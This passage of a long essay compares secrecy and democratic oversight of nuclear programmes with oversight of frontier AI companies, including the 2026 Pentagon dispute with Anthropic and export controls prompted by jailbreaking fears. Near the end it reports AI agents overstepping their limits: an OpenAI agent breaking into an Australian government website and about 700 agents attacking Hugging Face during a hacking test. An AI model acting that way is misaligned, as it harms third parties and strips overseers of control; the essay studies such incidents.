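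UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending* reports that, in a later inquiry into the Ministry of Defence's accounts for 2024–25, MPs found the information on nuclear costs too vague to challenge. Nuclear spending had reached £10.9 billion, or 18 per cent of the defence budget, and the committee expected the share to rise towards a quarter. An outline of what the ministry is building is useful, but an overseer also needs earlier estimates to compare with later ones.

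American officials have sometimes told the public more about British warheads than British ministers have. In February 2020, before the British government had announced its decision to Parliament, the Pentagon revealed that Britain was developing a replacement warhead alongside a new American one. A comment in *UK Nuclear Weapons*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, contrasts the opacity of the British programme with Congress's persistence in extracting answers. The comparison is a little unfair, since Congress has more staff and more power over budgets than Parliament. But the American disclosures weaken the claim that Britain must hide such facts for its own safety, because an enemy can read the American documents.

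A UK Trident missile went off course during a test in June 2016. The Commons voted the next month to renew the submarine fleet, and MPs learned of the failure only when a newspaper reported it in January 2017. Lord West, a former head of the navy, told a parliamentary committee that it had been "very routine" to publicise the results of these tests. The government could argue that announcing a failure would encourage an enemy, but if it publicises only successes, an enemy will soon infer from its silence that a test has failed.

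### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress tried a very different arrangement in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The act required the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills directly to both chambers. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal thought it was probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

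The committee never had complete access. Marshall, for example, refused to share the stockpile figures. But its members had security clearances, expert staff, control over legislation and enough time in their posts to understand the subject, all of which British MPs lacked in 1976.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy used its powers largely to promote nuclear technology. After the first Soviet test in 1949, Senator Brien McMahon, its chairman, and William Borden, its staff director, pressed Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb. Later members championed nuclear submarines and civilian power stations. They also defended a nuclear-powered bomber. President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, after about 15 years and a billion dollars had produced no flight under nuclear power. In 1957 the committee produced a law limiting what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident.

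Secrecy gave the committee a near-monopoly on information, so hardly anyone else in Congress knew enough to contradict its members, whose influence grew with the industry they oversaw. This weakens the argument supporters could make that promotion is a legitimate kind of control, and that elected representatives had a right to say so if they wanted more reactors and bombs than officials did.

The committee could also supervise effectively. Late in 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe, where allied forces were preparing to use American nuclear weapons in a war. They found allied aircraft on alert with American bombs on board, in some cases guarded by a lone American sentry with a rifle. Their secret report urged the government to fit the weapons with locks that would need a code from American commanders. Kennedy ordered such locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962. The committee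 got a dangerous fault corrected without first revealing it to the Soviet Union.

The public could not have known this at the time, so it could not tell the committee's good work from its lobbying. This is an example of Sagar's dilemma, which also arises when officials privately brief members of Congress about AI models. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several other committees. This weakened a single group of enthusiasts but also broke up a rare body of expertise.

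### The A-12

In January 1988 the US Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a contract with a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft. The navy ran the project as a special access programme, so even officials with security clearances had access only if they were on an approved list.

In April 1990 Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the navy's A-12 aircraft programme should continue. Weeks later the contractors told the navy that they would exceed the cost ceiling and miss the date of the first flight. Cheney cancelled the programme in January 1991, before any aircraft was complete. A navy inquiry led by Chester Paul Beach found that internal cost reports had already pointed to a serious overrun when Cheney testified. Officials who had seen these warnings had not made sure that Cheney received them.

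Secrecy made this easier because fewer independent analysts could examine the figures. But Beach put much of the blame on a culture in which managers played down bad news, a problem that unclassified programmes share. Oversight also worked faster than it had for Chevaline, since Cheney learned the truth within months and could still stop the project.

Secrecy did more harm in court. The government demanded that the contractors return about $1.35 billion. The contractors replied that the government had caused the delay by withholding what it knew about building stealth aircraft. Judges could not examine this defence without risking the exposure of military secrets. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court therefore left both sides where they were when the lawsuit began, and neither could collect on its claim. The dispute lasted until a settlement in 2014, 23 years after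 the cancellation, even though the plaintiffs were two of the country's largest arms companies and already knew many of the secrets.

### People whom secrecy exposed to harm

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it. They wanted to use the results to set safety limits for workers who handled the metal. The experiment began during the war, when the existence of plutonium was itself a secret, so the doctors had a security reason for not naming it, but not for using patients who had not agreed to take part.

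In April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission instructed that no document on human experiments be released if it "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that such papers be classified as secret. Officials rarely put these motives in writing, which makes the instruction important evidence. Congress had created a strong overseer, the Joint Committee, eight months earlier, but this did not prevent Haywood's instruction.

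A House subcommittee chaired by Edward Markey published a report on the plutonium injections and other radiation experiments in 1986, but the executive did little in response. In November 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, identified several of the patients by name. After a public outcry, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary promised to open the records, and President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in January 1994. Congress had had the essential facts for seven years before a newspaper series about individual patients moved the government to act on them.

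In October 1995 the Advisory Committee reported that the government had sponsored several thousand radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, many of them with small tracer doses that were unlikely to cause harm. With perhaps one exception, the plutonium patients had apparently not known what doctors were doing to them. The committee recommended apologies and compensation where officials had used secrecy to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits and so prevented people from pursuing a grievance. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people. It is uncertain whether the plutonium made any of the patients ill, but nearly all of them had died by then without the chance to take that question to court.

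French secrecy affected many more people. France carried out 193 nuclear tests in Polynesia between 1966 and 1996. The first 46 were in the atmosphere, and the rest were underground. The authorities hid their measurements, so residents did not know how much radioactivity had reached them. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, which in June 1973 ordered it to avoid tests that caused fallout on their territory. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and continued testing. The next year it announced the end of atmospheric testing, and the court then found that there was nothing left to decide.

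In 2013, after a legal campaign by veterans' associations, the defence ministry declassified about 2,000 pages of records. Sébastien Philippe, a researcher at Princeton, and his colleagues used them to recalculate the doses. They concluded that about 110,000 people, most of the population at the time, could have received more than one millisievert in a year, which is the threshold in French law. Someone who lived in the area and later developed one of the listed cancers is presumed to be a victim of the tests unless the authorities can show that the dose was lower. An official estimate that is too low can therefore deprive a sick person of compensation.

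The recalculation does not show how many people the tests made ill. Inserm, the French medical research institute, concluded in 2021 that the available studies could neither establish a strong link between the fallout and cancers in Polynesia nor rule one out. Better studies would have been easier to do in the 1970s, when the measurements had already been taken and the exposed people were still alive. In June 2025 a French National Assembly commission of inquiry recommended that France ask for forgiveness and make compensation easier to obtain.

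### Who controls the weapons in eight states

In a wider comparison, Born and colleagues, like van Buuren, found the executive in charge in every country. None left the decision to use nuclear weapons solely to the military. Legislatures differed much more, and the table gives their position in 2010.

| State | What the legislature could do | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Control budgets, pass laws, approve senior appointments | Little say over doctrine, deployment or use |
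| Britain | Refuse money and audit past spending | Rarely refused, and had no detailed control in advance |
| France | Vote on yearly budgets and five-year military programmes | A 1964 decree reserved nuclear authority for the president |
| Russia | Examine the yearly armaments programme | Secrecy laws kept members from hiring outside experts |
| China | Approve what the leadership had decided | No public evidence of any debate on nuclear weapons |
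| Israel | Examine the subject in a closed subcommittee | Little expertise, secret audit reports and press censorship |
| India | Debate the weapons and vote on defence spending | Their costs did not appear separately in the budget |
| Pakistan | Pass export controls | Military rulers repeatedly dissolved parliament |

According to the study, the legislatures of China, India, Pakistan and Russia lacked the power to control nuclear weapons effectively, while those of France and Israel chose not to challenge their governments seriously. More disclosure would help the French and Israeli legislatures only if their members wanted to use it. Expertise was scarce almost everywhere, and the rules that kept documents from legislators often also kept them from the specialists who could have explained them.

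Courts played little or no role. British citizens brought several challenges to nuclear policy with little success, partly because it is hard to prove a case without access to the documents. Russian courts served mainly to restrict public discussion.

Born and colleagues call the United States a genuine but imperfect model, and conclude that all eight countries have too little democratic control. They found no clear link between the type of government and "good governance", their term for results such as disarmament and a lower risk of nuclear use. China, for example, had a modest arsenal and had promised not to use it first, while the United States had built one of the two largest. This does not count against accountability, because people can be entitled to control a decision even if they would not make it better than somebody else.

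They seem too optimistic in arguing that a democracy would find it extremely difficult to start a large secret nuclear programme because legislators, courts and journalists would notice. Chevaline cost a billion pounds and stayed hidden for most of its development, although it was an upgrade rather than a new arsenal.

### How far the failures can be generalised

All of these cases became public because somebody eventually disclosed them. Programmes that nobody has exposed might be worse, or they might be dull and well run, and no sample of scandals can show which. Failures are probably more likely to come out than successes, since they leave angry staff, lawsuits and unpaid bills. But officials have the strongest reasons to bury the worst failures.

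Some secret projects go well. The US Air Force developed the F-117 stealth fighter under restrictions much like those on the A-12, and the plane entered service in 1983, five years before the government admitted that it existed. Its success shows competent engineering, but not necessarily good oversight. The locks on American weapons in Europe are better evidence that overseers can do their job in secret.

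Projects open to scrutiny also go badly. According to UK Parliament's *MPs report on the Ministry of Defence* (2012), the forecast cost of Britain's 15 largest defence projects rose by almost £500 million in a single year. Nuclear building work that auditors could examine has gone no better. UK Defence Journal's *Poor management blamed for £1.35bn nuclear project cost increase* reports MPs' complaints that the ministry had repeated mistakes they and auditors had criticised for more than 30 years. These examples support the Public Accounts Committee's guess in 2024 that hidden projects have problems too, but they do not show that secrecy causes the problems.

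Open information does not guarantee protection from injury either. The Advisory Committee found that at least several hundred American uranium miners had died of lung cancer caused by radon, a radioactive gas that ventilation could have reduced. Government doctors studied the miners from about 1950 and published some of their results, but federal and state agencies disagreed about who should act, and there was no enforceable federal limit until 1967. Radon in the mines probably killed far more people than the plutonium injections did, and classification was not the main reason for those deaths.

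The cases give stronger evidence about what overseers can do once a project goes wrong. In 1961 the Swiss parliament openly approved 871 million francs for 100 Mirage fighter aircraft. Three years later the government asked for another 576 million, about two-thirds more. Parliament set up its first committee of inquiry and cut the order to 57 aircraft, and the chief of the general staff lost his post. The cost of Britain's Chevaline project tripled in real terms, and by the time MPs heard of it, there was almost nothing left to cut.

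## Whether secrecy brings coercion with it

A government can keep a secret from most people by not telling them, but the engineers, clerks and soldiers who work with the secret have to know it, so the government has to control what they do with their knowledge. It asks about their politics, debts and friends before hiring them, may watch them while they work, and punishes them if they talk.

Critics of nuclear secrecy argue that these controls spread to outsiders. To judge whether an employee is trustworthy, an investigator has to ask about the employee's spouse and friends. A leak also involves a second person, often a reporter. A government that fears thieves or saboteurs may want to watch anyone who could become one.

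Some of these controls are coercive only in a weak sense. People who dislike background checks can take another job, and most citizens would want warhead factory staff to be vetted. The controls are harder to defend when they punish opinions rather than leaks, or when the accused cannot see the evidence.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the war and later chaired the panel of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the panel opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In November 1953 William Borden, who had pressed for that bomb as staff director of Congress's Joint Committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to block Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and the Commission suspended his security clearance in December.

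A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. The charges covered his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his Communist friends and relatives, most of whom the army had known about when it hired him. The government did have a serious complaint, because Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend's approach to him on passing information to the Soviet Union.

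Secrecy put Oppenheimer's defence at a disadvantage. The government's lawyer had a clearance and could surprise him with classified papers that the defence had never seen. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and had to leave the room when classified matters came up. The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed on what he and his lawyers discussed.

In 1954 a security board found J. Robert Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four to one, citing his character and associations rather than his views on the hydrogen bomb. His consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so officials who only wanted to keep him away from secrets could have let it lapse.

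Oppenheimer kept his freedom and his post as head of a research institute in Princeton. But an adviser without a clearance cannot see what he is advising on, so the decision to revoke his took out of the debate one of the few people who knew enough to contradict officials. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

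### Vanunu's abduction

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at its nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985 and secretly took about 60 photographs there. In 1986 he gave them to the *Sunday Times* in London. Specialists who studied his evidence for the newspaper thought Israel might have built between 100 and 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had believed.

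On 30 September 1986 an Israeli agent posing as an American tourist persuaded Vanunu to fly with her to Rome. Other agents drugged him there and put him on a ship to Israel. The newspaper published his story five days later. An Israeli court tried him in secret, convicted him of treason and espionage, and sentenced him to 18 years. Reporters learned how he had got to Israel because he wrote it on his palm and held it against the window of a police van.

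Vanunu spent more than 11 years in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government forbade him to leave Israel or to speak to foreigners without permission. In 2010 he spent about three more months in prison for breaking these rules.

Israel had a case for prosecuting Mordechai Vanunu, because he had promised in writing to keep the secret and then described a weapons plant to a newspaper that Israel's enemies could read. Most nuclear states would have put him on trial. The abduction is harder to defend, but the secrecy may help explain it. Israel would probably have had to tell a foreign court what he had revealed if it had asked Britain to extradite him. The later restrictions on him rest on the claim that he still knew something harmful, which became less plausible each year after he left Dimona.

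The abduction did not stop publication, so it probably served mainly to warn other insiders. That weakens Sagar's argument, which relies on leaks to expose wrongdoing, because few people will risk 18 years in prison to inform the public. Both cases are famous partly because they are extreme, so they do not show how the average employee with a clearance is treated.

### Guarding plutonium

In the 1970s several writers argued that nuclear power could lead to coercion on a much larger scale. American utilities wanted to recycle plutonium, which forms when a reactor burns uranium. Normally the plutonium stays mixed with waste so radioactive that a thief could not safely handle it. Recycling would mean separating the plutonium and shipping it to factories that make new fuel.

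When Russell Ayres published *Policing Plutonium* in a Harvard law journal in 1975, the methods for building a crude nuclear bomb were already public knowledge. He thought plutonium was the only necessary material that was not sold commercially. Accounting could not protect it, because the rules tolerated an error of 0.5 per cent, and a patient employee might collect enough for a bomb within that margin.

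The industry would therefore have to examine its workers. In 1974 Congress authorised investigations of their "character, associations, and loyalty". Ayres reports that the Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma had already made its staff take lie-detector tests. It asked them whether they had talked to reporters, belonged to the union, taken part in anti-nuclear activities or had an affair with a colleague. Workers who refused the test lost their posts and had to do menial jobs.

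A report to the Atomic Energy Commission recommended preparing for an attack by 15 trained men, up to three of them insiders, and called infiltration of suspect groups the most important kind of intelligence. Ayres expected little resistance from judges, who had allowed almost unlimited use of informers. They had refused none of the 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972.

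If someone stole plutonium, the police would have to search for it. Detectors of the time could hardly find well-enclosed plutonium from a distance, so officers would have to enter homes and cars, perhaps across a whole city and without warrants. Ayres thought the government might declare martial law.

He argued that even without malicious officials, each measure would seem reasonable once the plutonium was in circulation, because no judge would want to be responsible for a nuclear explosion. Society therefore had to weigh the loss of liberty before it chose the technology. He also saw that giving up liberty might not bring security, because a determined infiltrator would take care to look innocent.

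In Britain, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution came to a similar view in *Nuclear Power and the Environment* (1976), known as the Flowers report. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, was a nuclear physicist who sat on the board of the country's Atomic Energy Authority. The commission feared that surveillance would grow gradually with the stock of plutonium, and it advised against relying on plutonium for energy if there was a reasonable alternative.

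In *Der Atomstaat* (1977), published in English as *The Nuclear State*, the journalist Robert Jungk argued that an industry whose accidents could be so terrible would not tolerate strikes, dissent or ordinary human weakness, and that the state protecting it would become authoritarian. Winner made a similar claim about the bomb but confined it to the system that controls the weapon, while Jungk applied his to the whole society.

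### Which predictions came true

The main American prediction was never properly tested, because President Jimmy Carter put off commercial plutonium recycling indefinitely in 1977. He did so mainly out of fear that other countries would use the same technology to make bombs.

France is a better test, because it has recycled plutonium in its power stations since the 1980s and moves it by road across the country. It vets the workers, sends armed guards with the lorries and keeps the routes secret. It has not become the authoritarian state that Jungk predicted. It has not declared martial law or searched whole cities for plutonium, and it still has elections and an active anti-nuclear movement.

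The predictions about employees were more accurate. Diamond (1981) lists the protections already required at American nuclear sites, including barriers, surveillance, alarms and deadly force when necessary. Since 1991, people who want unescorted access to an American nuclear power station have had to undergo a background investigation and a psychological assessment. In Britain, a 1976 law allowed the Atomic Energy Authority's own police to carry guns.

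Some people who had done nothing wrong also came under suspicion. In 1976 West German intelligence officers broke into the home of Klaus Traube and planted a microphone. Traube managed the company building the country's fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce plutonium, and he had met people with links to terrorists. The officers found nothing against him, but he lost his job. After *Der Spiegel* exposed the operation in 1977, he became a well-known opponent of nuclear power.

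German police also confronted large crowds at reactor sites. But in 1985 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that officials had gone too far in banning demonstrations across a wide area around the planned Brokdorf reactor. The judgment became a foundation of the right to protest in Germany. Pressure for security can therefore lead courts to define a liberty more firmly, which Ayres did not expect.

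Ayres's fear of mass searches came partly true in a form he had not described. *U.S. News & World Report* revealed in December 2005 that American officials had secretly measured radiation, without warrants, at more than 100 Muslim sites around Washington, including mosques and homes. Officials said they had worked only from places open to the public. Nobody had stolen any plutonium; the searches followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Germany's surveillance in the 1970s likewise followed a wave of left-wing terrorism, so the nuclear industry was not solely to blame for either.

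His most alarming predictions, such as martial law, depended on a large theft, and no such theft has become public. *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, by the lawyer John Barton, explains why even one could have lasting effects. Officials would remember what they had got away with, courts might approve it, and a frightened public might demand that the government be given further powers.

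The plutonium argument is about the failure of secrecy. Ayres warned about guards and informers because the instructions for a bomb were already public. If secrecy could still have kept that knowledge from thieves, the plutonium would have needed less protection. Coercion can therefore come from protecting information, as with Vanunu, or from protecting a dangerous material when the information is already public. Publishing more would reduce the first kind of coercion but might increase the second.

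### Why the United States did not become a garrison state

The American political scientist Harold Lasswell described a more general danger before the atomic bomb existed. In *The Garrison State* (1941) he imagined a world in which "specialists on violence" became the most powerful group in society. Because aircraft could bomb any city, the whole population would live under threat, and rulers would use people's fear to direct labour, control opinion and make elections meaningless. Lasswell presented this as a possibility to guard against, not a certainty.

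*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), by the Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg, examines why the United States did not become a garrison state. Friedberg argues that the Cold War created pressure for a much stronger state, but American institutions and beliefs resisted it. Power was divided between the president and Congress, business opposed central planning, and many voters disliked taxes and compulsion. Congress rejected universal military training. The government bought most of its weapons from private companies, and it ended conscription in 1973. Military spending fell from about 14 per cent of national output in 1953 to about 5 per cent in the late 1970s.

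Friedberg's work is good evidence that a long nuclear rivalry need not militarise a whole society, but it is weaker evidence about secrecy, because he mainly examines money, manpower and industry. Keeping secret files takes little money and no conscription, so voters who hate taxes have no particular reason to resist it. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a covert campaign to disrupt groups it considered subversive, including civil rights organisations. Most Americans learned of it only after burglars stole documents from an FBI office in 1971.

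Nuclear weapons may have helped to prevent the garrison state. Eisenhower relied on them partly because they were cheaper than large armies. Scarry worried that so few people are needed to use them, but this also spared many young men from conscription. A nuclear state can take away citizens' influence over war without coercing most of them.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Friedberg's explanation applies to a danger from a rival government. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if the danger came from almost anyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

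Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Suppose physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept such a simple recipe secret for long. Among billions of people, a few would always have wanted to use it, and Bostrom concludes that cities would not have survived.

The argument depends on three features of the present world. States cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly doing things most people disapprove of, the world cannot reliably solve its shared problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. If an easily used black ball appeared, the first feature would be fatal, so a state would have to detect preparations almost everywhere and intervene within minutes. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and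 microphones, and software that flags suspicious acts to human officers.

He does not recommend building this system now. He says it could be abused, and that the hypothesis is a reason to build it that other reasons may outweigh. His claim is conditional, and it is hard to fault within its assumptions, because privacy at home would not last if anyone could destroy a city from their kitchen.

The main reply is that such surveillance would itself be a catastrophic danger. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that better surveillance could help a totalitarian government last indefinitely by helping it find opponents before they organised. The people running Bostrom's system could also exempt themselves from it, and they might be the most likely to misuse a black ball. A society deciding whether to build the system would have to weigh a disaster that might never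 happen against the power its operators would hold from the start.

Surveillance would have to be in place before anyone discovered the dangerous technology, so its defenders could not point to that technology to justify it. They also could not describe the technology in detail without teaching someone how to make it. Citizens would therefore have to accept extremely intrusive surveillance on trust.

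Limiting a scarce ingredient is usually less intrusive than mass surveillance. Nuclear weapons have not required a camera in every home because fissile material is hard to make and governments can guard it. Bostrom's argument is strongest for a technology without such a bottleneck. Frontier AI still has one at the development stage because a few companies train most of the leading models. A government that wants control can therefore put pressure on those companies instead of on the whole population.

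### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States government did this twice in 2026, both times to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The first dispute was over what the military could do with the models. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

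In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company kept them because it thought Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

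The department objected to a supplier setting the limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and he later wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. Department spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, also denied that the department wanted what Anthropic feared. He said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

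Hegseth gave the company three days. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

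Two courts then ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in her case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior official had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

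On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the law behind this designation covers risks from "any person", and that the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even without later access. The majority attributed the designation to the refused contract term, not to Anthropic's public advocacy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The California order seems to describe the same events, but treats them as much less serious. According to that order,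 the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, Anthropic had helped to fix the problem, and it had told the department that it did not object to the operation.

The case was still open in November 2026. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the department could exclude Claude from its own contracts, but the California judgment blocked the wider ban.

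Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. That is a good reason for the department to buy from another company, as Judge Lin accepted it was free to do, but not for it to stop a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. A few executives made the decision to refuse, so it differs from the refusal by thousands of soldiers that Scarry values as a check on war, though the two may look alike.

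Secrecy made the disputed terms weaker than they looked, though it did not cause the dispute. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it could not have known whether the department was obeying the two limits. Like Oppenheimer's lawyers, the company had to answer a case it had not fully seen, because the government disclosed some of the documents behind the designation only after Anthropic sued.

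### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The second intervention came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

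The government feared that hostile users could exploit the models. *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) reports that officials thought the models were vulnerable to jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The worry was plausible, since Anthropic had reported that an earlier version of Mythos could find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. But nationality is a crude test of who is dangerous, as union membership was at the Kerr-McGee plant.

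The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The pressure produced these concessions in less than three weeks, without a new law or a trial.

The order could look like another punishment, because Anthropic was suing the government at the time. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials also asked OpenAI, a rival developer, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which suggests a wider concern about security. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, so the evidence is mixed.

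In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The June order had shut down both models on the day it arrived, before anyone outside the government could test the reasons for it.

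## Whether the same pressures act on companies

The Commerce Department could take two of the most advanced AI models offline in a day because Anthropic, which made them, is subject to a government. Nuclear states have no government over them, which is why France could defy the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in Polynesia. When an Australian parliamentary committee asked in October 2026 why an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by itself) had broken into a government website, a senior executive flew to Sydney and apologised.

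Frontier AI companies are therefore legally easier to control than nuclear states. But a government can use its power over a company only if it knows what the company has built and what has gone wrong. Companies have their own reasons to withhold this information, and voters have not authorised them to decide what to disclose.

### Speed, hands, scale and defence

The argument for nuclear monarchy starts from the few minutes between detecting missiles and being hit by them. A company has no such deadline when it decides whether to train a model, use it internally or release it. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. A committee of legislators could have met several times in the roughly six weeks before the company announced that it would not release the model to the public.

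Events can move much faster once a model is running. For example, an agent may break into a computer system before anyone notices. That is a reason to let more people stop the model, since a mistaken shutdown wastes some money and time but can be reversed, unlike a mistaken missile launch.

A company needs many engineers to build a frontier model but very few people to use it. Companies also want their models to do more of the engineering, which would reduce the number of employees who could refuse to cooperate or warn an overseer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. A human operation of that size would have given hundreds of people the chance to object. AI companies may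 come to resemble nuclear states more closely in how few people's cooperation they need.

The scale of harm is harder to compare. Hiroshima showed what one bomb could do, but estimates of the worst AI could do are forecasts, and experts disagree about them. The AI incidents of 2026 left courts and parliaments intact, so those institutions can still punish a company for what has happened. They would be less useful after the kind of catastrophe that some of the companies' own researchers fear.

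The two cases differ most in defence. A city gains almost nothing from learning how an enemy's warhead works, because it cannot stop the missile, but a software maker who learns of a flaw can usually repair it. Secrecy about AI hacking can therefore leave potential victims exposed in a way that secrecy about warheads mostly does not. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in hacking, though companies can train models to refuse dangerous biological questions without hindering defenders as much.

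A company's justification for secrecy also depends on what it is hiding. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. Stolen weights are therefore much closer to a finished weapon than a stolen bomb design is, so a company has a better reason to guard them than a government has to guard most of its nuclear files. That reason does not justify hiding accidents, safety test results or the fact that a model exists.

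### Theft, misuse and fear of rivals

Three of the pressures behind nuclear secrecy apply to companies with little change. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised the habit of treating a model as safe until its release. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, even if the company stops using it, because the weights remain on the company's computers. METR accepts that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection, because thieves do not know what to look for. The Manhattan Project's security officers could have made the same argument, and Flerov's letter to Stalin supports it.

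Secrecy works less well against misuse. It may keep a dangerous model from criminals, but it also gives the company's own staff a chance to misuse the model unobserved. METR thinks the public would probably not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful AI. It also objects that developing a model in secret exposes people to risk without their knowledge or consent. METR does not ask companies to publish everything, and compares its proposal to the way researchers give a manufacturer time to fix a software flaw before they announce it.

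Fear of rivals may be the strongest of the three. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading developers increasingly thought a slowdown might be needed, but that none could risk slowing down alone. By then more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support an international way of regulating the pace of development. Unlike rival states, rival companies in the same country have a single legislature that can bind them all. But it cannot bind their foreign competitors, and a company that wants to avoid regulation can always cite those competitors as a reason.

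### Trade secrets, investors and lawsuits

Trade secrets add a new pressure to withhold information. The law protects them because they are worth money to the holder, whether or not disclosure would endanger anyone. A company may have a good commercial reason to hide how it prepared its training data, but that reason carries little weight once the information bears on a danger to other people. An overseer should therefore ask whether a company is withholding information for security or to protect itself from competitors. Both reasons often apply to the same document, and a company that cites security may be worried mainly about competition.

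Investors can push a company towards secrecy or disclosure. They may lose money when it admits a problem, but securities law lets them sue if it hides a serious one. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its share prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. Few governments have described their own weapons programmes so bluntly. But the warning is too general to show which model is dangerous or why, even though it protects the company against lawsuits.

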